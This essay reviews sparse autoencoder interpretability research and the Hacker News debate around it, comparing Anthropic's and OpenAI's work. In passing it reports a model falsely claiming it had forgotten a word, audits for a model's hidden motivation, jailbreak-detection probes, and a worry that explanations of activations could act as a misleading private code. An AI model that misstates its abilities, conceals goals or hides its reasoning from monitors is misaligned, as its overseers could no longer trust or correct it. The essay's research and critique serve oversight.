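The surviving HN comments contain little doubt about the safety value of the work. One person praised Anthropic for trying to start a "race to the top" in alignment. The closest to an objection came from the commenter who denied that language models have goals. This commenter also doubted that training on human feedback was extensive enough to give a model "a goal of manipulating the listener", as opposed to a preference for certain wording. If the commenter is right, there might not be much deception for the features to detect.

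But a model can say false things without such a goal. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, and it claimed that it had, though it can't do this within a conversation. A feature for internal conflict was active just before this answer. When they clamped that feature to twice its maximum, Claude repeated the word and explained that it couldn't forget it. This is only one simple example, but it shows how features might help to catch or correct a false statement, whatever the model's goals.

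The researchers were themselves cautious about what their results meant for safety. They weren't surprised to find features for betrayal and killer robots, since Claude's training data must contain many stories about both. They thought it more important to learn when such features activate, for instance during jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They also had no direct way to measure interpretability, which was their goal, and weren't sure how good a proxy the training loss was.

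Anthropic's researchers also thought they had probably missed most of the model's features, perhaps by orders of magnitude. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the largest sparse autoencoder had features for only about 60% of them. Finding every feature with current methods would take more compute than training the model did. In the July update, Chris Olah of Anthropic called the rarest features a possible "dark matter" that researchers may never observe directly.

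This is a serious gap for safety, because failing to find a dangerous feature doesn't show that the model lacks it. AIZI checked 22 safety-related features that Anthropic had listed from the smallest SAE and found counterparts for only 7 of them among the features listed from the largest. A reader replied that the lists were probably incomplete, and was 80% confident that a search of the full set of features would turn up counterparts for at least some of the other 15.

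### Casper's criticism and the replies

The fullest criticism came from Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher writing outside HN. He had published ten predictions on LessWrong about Anthropic's next SAE paper, with a probability for each. On the day the paper came out, he judged that it had fulfilled three. For a prediction with probability $p$, he gave the paper $1-p$ points if it came true and subtracted $p$ points if it didn't, for a total of −0.74. This equals the number of fulfilled predictions minus the sum of his probabilities, so the paper fulfilled 3 predictions when he had expected 3.74, a fairly small shortfall.

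His main complaint was that the experiments, which he praised, were mostly "cherry-picked proofs of concept", and that Anthropic had not shown that SAEs could compete with other methods on a practical task, such as finding and removing a harmful behaviour. He was beginning to worry about "safety washing", meaning research that does more for a company's image than for safety. He also thought Anthropic's publicity had encouraged people to believe that interpretability was solved.

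Several readers thought this was too harsh. One argued that it was important to know whether the method would scale, and that independent researchers couldn't test this, though they could do some of the other missing tests. Another said it was unfair to blame Anthropic for a policy memo that claimed the problem had been resolved, since Olah had told the *New York Times* there were "lots of other challenges ahead". Casper called these points about the publicity "basically fair", but still thought researchers should write defensively. When someone asked whether steering was a practical use, he answered that nobody had compared it with the alternatives. AxBench later made that comparison, and SAEs performed poorly.

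### Detecting harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the kind of test Casper had wanted. They used SAEs to detect prompts from users with harmful intentions. An ordinary linear probe can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples, and they hoped a probe limited to a few meaningful SAE features would work better on new examples.

They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks. Some of the test prompts looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals. The ordinary linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. About 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, and further training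 of the SAE on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, which suggests that the SAE had lost relevant information.

Templeton and colleagues found that features often steered better than directions calculated from one or a few examples, but warned that this might not be an advantage in practice. Features had no advantage over directions calculated from thousands of examples, at least for detection.

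The DeepMind team put fundamental research on SAEs on hold, partly because of other negative results, including AxBench, but they didn't consider SAEs useless. Their own SAE had revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, so a probe could have told them apart without detecting harm. But in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, some of whom also co-wrote the DeepMind study, got similar results on that sort of task with simple methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recalled being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare against.

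Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe at this task, so the result was weak evidence of whether SAEs decompose activations correctly. A member of the DeepMind team replied that people need to detect harmful intent, and that a large gap between the two methods was still "a bad look for SAEs".

Marks also made what is probably the best case for SAEs. He treats them as a rough way of grouping activations, and thinks interpretability is most useful when nobody can collect the examples that a probe would need. For instance, a model might give the answer it represents as true, or the answer it predicts the user believes. If the two are usually the same, it is hard to tell from examples which one the model is giving, but its features might show it. In an earlier study, he and his colleagues used features to stop a classifier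 from relying on gender, without any data that isolated gender. Later work showed that simply deleting gendered words also worked well, which made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems.

Peng and colleagues made a similar distinction between discovery and detection in their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

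### From features to sentences

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. The HN user instagraham (2026) submitted the announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders*. After 12 hours the submission had 239 points and 80 comments, more points than either of the May 2024 pages on Plushcap's list.

The method uses two language models. One receives activations from a single layer and writes text about them, and the other receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. An SAE works on the same principle but uses a list of active features in place of the text.

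Users soon raised the tea-leaves objection again. rao-v liked the approach but wrote that of course one can encode activations in "plausible sounding text", and asked how anyone could tell whether the text reflected what the model was thinking. lern_too_spel pointed out that the text would work even if it said the opposite of what the activations meant, as long as the second model could decode it. Some users were also concerned that Anthropic had started the training with texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 imagined what a model might be thinking.

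There was some evidence against a private code. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French would ruin a code that depended on exact words, but chilmers quoted the paper as saying that these changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse. A code that consistently swapped meanings might survive them, as in the children's game Opposite Day, dontlikeyoueith's example. In response to the general worry, NiloCK argued that the two models never see the original prompt, so it would be quite a coincidence if their text fitted the conversation but had nothing to do with the activations.

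Commenters also discussed a test similar to clamping, in which the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description of Claude planning a rhyme, and Claude's output changed to match. According to phire, this worked only about half the time, perhaps because some trace of the rabbit remained elsewhere in the text. The most hostile commenter, x312, linked to DeepMind's negative results and accused Anthropic of "overclaiming on questionable research results".

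SAEs were still in use by then. The user jimmySixDOF noted that the Chinese developers of the Qwen models had released an SAE toolkit for them, and aesthesia replied that SAEs were useful but "a different thing entirely".

In a test quoted by comex, an auditor using the new method discovered a model's hidden motivation 12–15% of the time, which comex thought was apparently better than existing techniques but still rather low. The method also helped Anthropic find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Destructotor described the cause as faulty training examples that paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer.

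## How did the work compare with OpenAI's?

HN readers compared Anthropic with OpenAI before OpenAI had published anything similar. One commenter in the May thread, who had been "pretty upset" when OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team the week before, found Anthropic's commitment to publishing "very refreshing". The commenter who credited Anthropic with a "race to the top" added that the other big companies didn't seem to be doing enough to race with it.

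OpenAI set up the superalignment team in 2023 under Jan Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. According to AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview with Leike, the team hoped to work out within four years how to keep superintelligent AI under control. It planned to build a trustworthy AI system as good at safety research as a person, then have that system solve the rest of the problem. Both leaders announced their resignations on 14 May 2024. Fortune (2024) listed three other safety researchers who had already left, one of them reportedly fired for leaking information. On 17 May, Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold it into its wider research. Leike wrote that day that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities.

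Anthropic's paper came out four days later, which another commenter called "strategic timing". The contrast made Anthropic look good, but the commenter had no evidence that the timing was deliberate, and the research must have taken far longer than four days.

One commenter liked the research but didn't think safety was worth competing over, and called Anthropic's safety project "basically entirely fictional", as if the bits in the model were going to "come alive and eat them". Someone answered that a virus isn't alive either, and that one had just caused a pandemic. Another comment was that models could act like that only if people ran them in a loop with tools, "so mostly don't do that". People mostly haven't followed this advice, and running models that way is now common.

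### Keeping only the largest features

OpenAI published its own study on 6 June 2024, 16 days after Anthropic's. It announced the work in a blog post, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives the details. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model.

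Anthropic's SAEs keep most features off by penalizing their total activity. Gao and colleagues used a simpler rule, TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest features for each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\mathrm{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b})\right)$$

The symbols mean the same as in Anthropic's encoder, except that $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of learned constants and $\mathbf{z}$ lists how active each feature is. If $k$ is 2 and four features have scores of 5, 3, 0.8 and 0.4, the first two keep their scores and the others become zero. This rule already limits the number of active features, so the main training loss is the reconstruction error, with no penalty. Makhzani and Frey proposed this type of autoencoder in 2013.

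The penalty also has a side effect that TopK avoids. Suppose that only one feature is active, its direction has length 1, and an activity of $a$ would rebuild the activations perfectly. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, an activity of $f$ costs

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

This is lowest at $f = a - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 2$, a feature that should have an activity of 5 gets only 4, and one that should have 0.8 drops to zero. The penalty therefore weakens even the features that the SAE needs. Gao and colleagues checked for this by fixing which features were active and recalculating how active they should be. This tended to raise the activities with the penalty, but not with TopK. The correction closed only part of the gap between the two methods, so TopK must have other advantages too.

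TopK lets researchers choose the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting $\lambda$ until they get roughly the number they want. But it gives every token exactly $k$ features, whether the token is a comma or part of a technical term, and Gao and colleagues thought this was probably not ideal.

In OpenAI's tests, TopK rebuilt activations more accurately than the penalty method for the same number of active features, and its lead grew as the SAEs got larger. Gated SAEs, which decide separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, did about as well as TopK on one of the main comparisons. OpenAI trained its own penalty SAEs for these tests, so the results don't directly compare TopK with Anthropic's SAEs for Claude.

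### Dead features

Anthropic's largest SAE had about twice as many features as OpenAI's, but most of them were dead, meaning they never activated. By the same definition, only 7% of OpenAI's were dead, so OpenAI had more working features.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
| Position in the model | Halfway through | Five-sixths of the way through |
| Features in the largest SAE | 34 million | 16 million |
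| Dead features | 65% | 7% |
| Working features | About 12 million | About 15 million |
| What keeps features sparse | A penalty on total activity | Keeping only the $k$ largest |

A dead feature stays dead because training adjusts a feature only when it contributes to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues used two remedies. They started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that it initially responded to the same pattern it would add to the reconstruction. At each training step, they also used the few hundred dead features closest to activating to reconstruct what the active features had missed, and added a small term to the loss that penalized errors in this second reconstruction. This added only about 10% to the computation. Without such measures, up to 90% of features died in one set of tests on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019.

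These remedies did more than TopK to reduce dead features, since OpenAI's own penalty SAEs also had few of them. The comparison with Anthropic is a little unfair, because dead features become more common as SAEs grow and Anthropic's SAE was larger.

### A model trained with ten times less compute

To measure how much of GPT-4 their features captured, Gao and colleagues replaced the activations at the layer they had studied with the SAE's reconstruction, then ran the remaining layers as usual. GPT-4's text predictions worsened to about the level of a model trained with 10% of the compute that OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-4 (pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text). The 10% figure shows how much the model loses when it has to rely on the features, and doesn't mean that the SAE reduces the compute needed to run GPT-4.

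The usual measure would have made the same SAE look nearly perfect. It compares the damage from using the SAE's reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, and on this measure the SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. For example, if a model's prediction loss is normally 2, rises to 12 with the activations at zero, and is 2.18 with the reconstruction, the SAE has avoided 9.82 of the 10 points of added loss, or 98.2%. Zeroing the activations damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison, but an increase of 0.18 may be as large as the difference between two generations of models.

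Anthropic had reported that its SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance of Claude's activations. OpenAI's figure measures a different quantity, so we can't tell which lab's features captured more of its model. But OpenAI's figure is easier to interpret. It shows that the SAE misses some of what GPT-4 uses to make its predictions, which is a useful warning for anyone who hopes to check a model's safety by reading its features.

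Larger SAEs would help, but perhaps not enough. Gao and colleagues found that the error fell with training compute approximately as

$$\text{error} = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the SAE as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute, and an error of 1 is no better than always guessing the average activations. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the second term by about 18% but leaves the 0.09 unchanged. If the formula held all the way to $C = 1$, which is far beyond anything they tried, about 15% of the variance would still be missing. They hadn't expected a lower limit, since a large enough SAE can in principle rebuild anything, and they suspect that some of the activations are unstructured noise. In its blog post, OpenAI estimated that a full map of a leading model's concepts might need billions or even trillions of features.

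### How each lab tested its features

Anthropic's best evidence came from close study of a few features, such as those for the Golden Gate Bridge and for code errors. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI mostly designed automatic tests to run on many features, which makes cherry-picking less of a worry.

In one test, OpenAI collected 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a text is in Spanish or whether a person is still alive, and looked for the single feature that best predicted each answer. The scores for the GPT-4 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) improved during training, even though the SAEs weren't trained on the answers. This is encouraging, but the test can only check for concepts that researchers have already thought of.

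Another test dealt with descriptions that are too broad, which was also AIZI's complaint about the bridge feature. Gao and colleagues mention a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". Describing it as a feature for "stop" could score high on a common interpretability test because the description covers every case where the feature activates, even though it also covers many where it doesn't. They therefore had a program describe each feature by short patterns of words with blanks, and counted both misses and false alarms. On GPT-2 small, the patterns matched over 1.5 times as many activations for TopK features as for penalty SAE features, with slightly more false alarms.

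OpenAI's researchers also switched off features one at a time to see how much of GPT-2's output changed. The effects were fairly specific. By their measure, removing a feature affected the equivalent of 10–14% of the scores for possible next words, compared with 60% for removing a single number from the activations.

OpenAI did much less steering. Gao and colleagues clamped a profanity feature in GPT-2 to negative values, and the model swore much less, though it sometimes still copied swear words from the prompt. They reported no such experiment on GPT-4, so there was no OpenAI counterpart to Golden Gate Claude. They found GPT-4 features that responded to the same concept in several languages, and others for technical ideas such as algebraic rings. But they wrote that many randomly sampled activations of the GPT-4 features were "not yet adequately monosemantic".

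OpenAI's study is still a valuable replication. OpenAI used a different model and a different way of keeping features sparse, and it also found millions of features, many of them readable. Anthropic's result was therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of Claude or a mistake in Anthropic's code. The replication is weaker evidence against the commenter's worry about reading tea leaves, because both labs used SAEs and any illusion that SAEs produce could have fooled them both.

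### What outsiders could use

Several people in the May thread wanted to try the method themselves. One asked whether Anthropic had provided code, or enough detail to repeat the work on Meta's open model Llama 3. Another said Anthropic was deliberately not releasing tools for its own models, for safety reasons, but that people could probably follow its method on an open one. Someone else was looking for partners to work on models small enough to run at home.

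OpenAI's release suited these readers better than Anthropic's. It included the training code, a full set of SAEs for GPT-2 small, and a website for browsing features from both GPT-2 and GPT-4, which Willison thought was the most fun part. The GPT-2 features are also on Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring SAEs. But people outside OpenAI could only look at GPT-4's features, not turn them up or down, while Golden Gate Claude had at least let them talk to a model with one feature turned up.

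In May, a commenter had praised Anthropic for publishing while OpenAI's safety team was breaking up. On this evidence, OpenAI was at least as open about SAEs, largely because of researchers from the team it had just dissolved.

### Was OpenAI's paper a rushed answer?

OpenAI's post was among the top ten on HN on 6 June, according to *Super Heavy has splashed down in The Gulf of Mexico* (2024), an episode of the AI-generated podcast Hacker News Recap. The comments on the post (item 40599749) are not available, so we don't know how HN readers compared the two studies. Developer Herald's *Peeking into the Neural Soul*, an anonymous, undated summary, reports that some commenters thought OpenAI had rushed its work out in response to Anthropic, while others valued the replication. The summary doesn't name the commenters, so it is weak evidence of what they wrote, but the suspicion that OpenAI rushed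 is easy to check against the paper.

A few details fit this. Gao and colleagues ran out of compute before they could fully train their largest SAE. Their reference list includes web pages they accessed on 21 May, the day Anthropic's paper came out, and on 24 May. They also cite that paper several times and partly followed its method when searching for safety-related features, so they probably revised the manuscript in those two weeks.

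But most of the work must be older. The researchers trained the 16-million-feature SAE on 40 billion tokens, tested many smaller ones, and wrote special software to spread the largest across hundreds of processors. They credit the project to the "Superalignment Interpretability team", part of the team that OpenAI dissolved in mid-May. Willison (2024) noted in *6th June 2024* that two of the nine authors, Sutskever and Leike, had left within the past month. In the acknowledgments, the researchers thank another OpenAI employee for supporting the work after the two men left.

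The acknowledgments in OpenAI's paper show even more clearly that the lab was working on autoencoders before Anthropic published its results for Claude. Gao and colleagues thank William Saunders for an early tool for visualizing autoencoders, and Saunders, according to Fortune, had left OpenAI before mid-May. He has written that he managed a group there that tried to understand features in language models. The two labs were also in contact, since Trenton Bricken, who worked on both of Anthropic's papers, commented on an earlier draft of OpenAI's.

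ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted OpenAI's paper for 2025. That suggests the work is good, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI rushed the paper out, since a hurried paper can still be sound. OpenAI may well have published sooner because of Anthropic, but it could not have done the research in the 16 days between the two papers.
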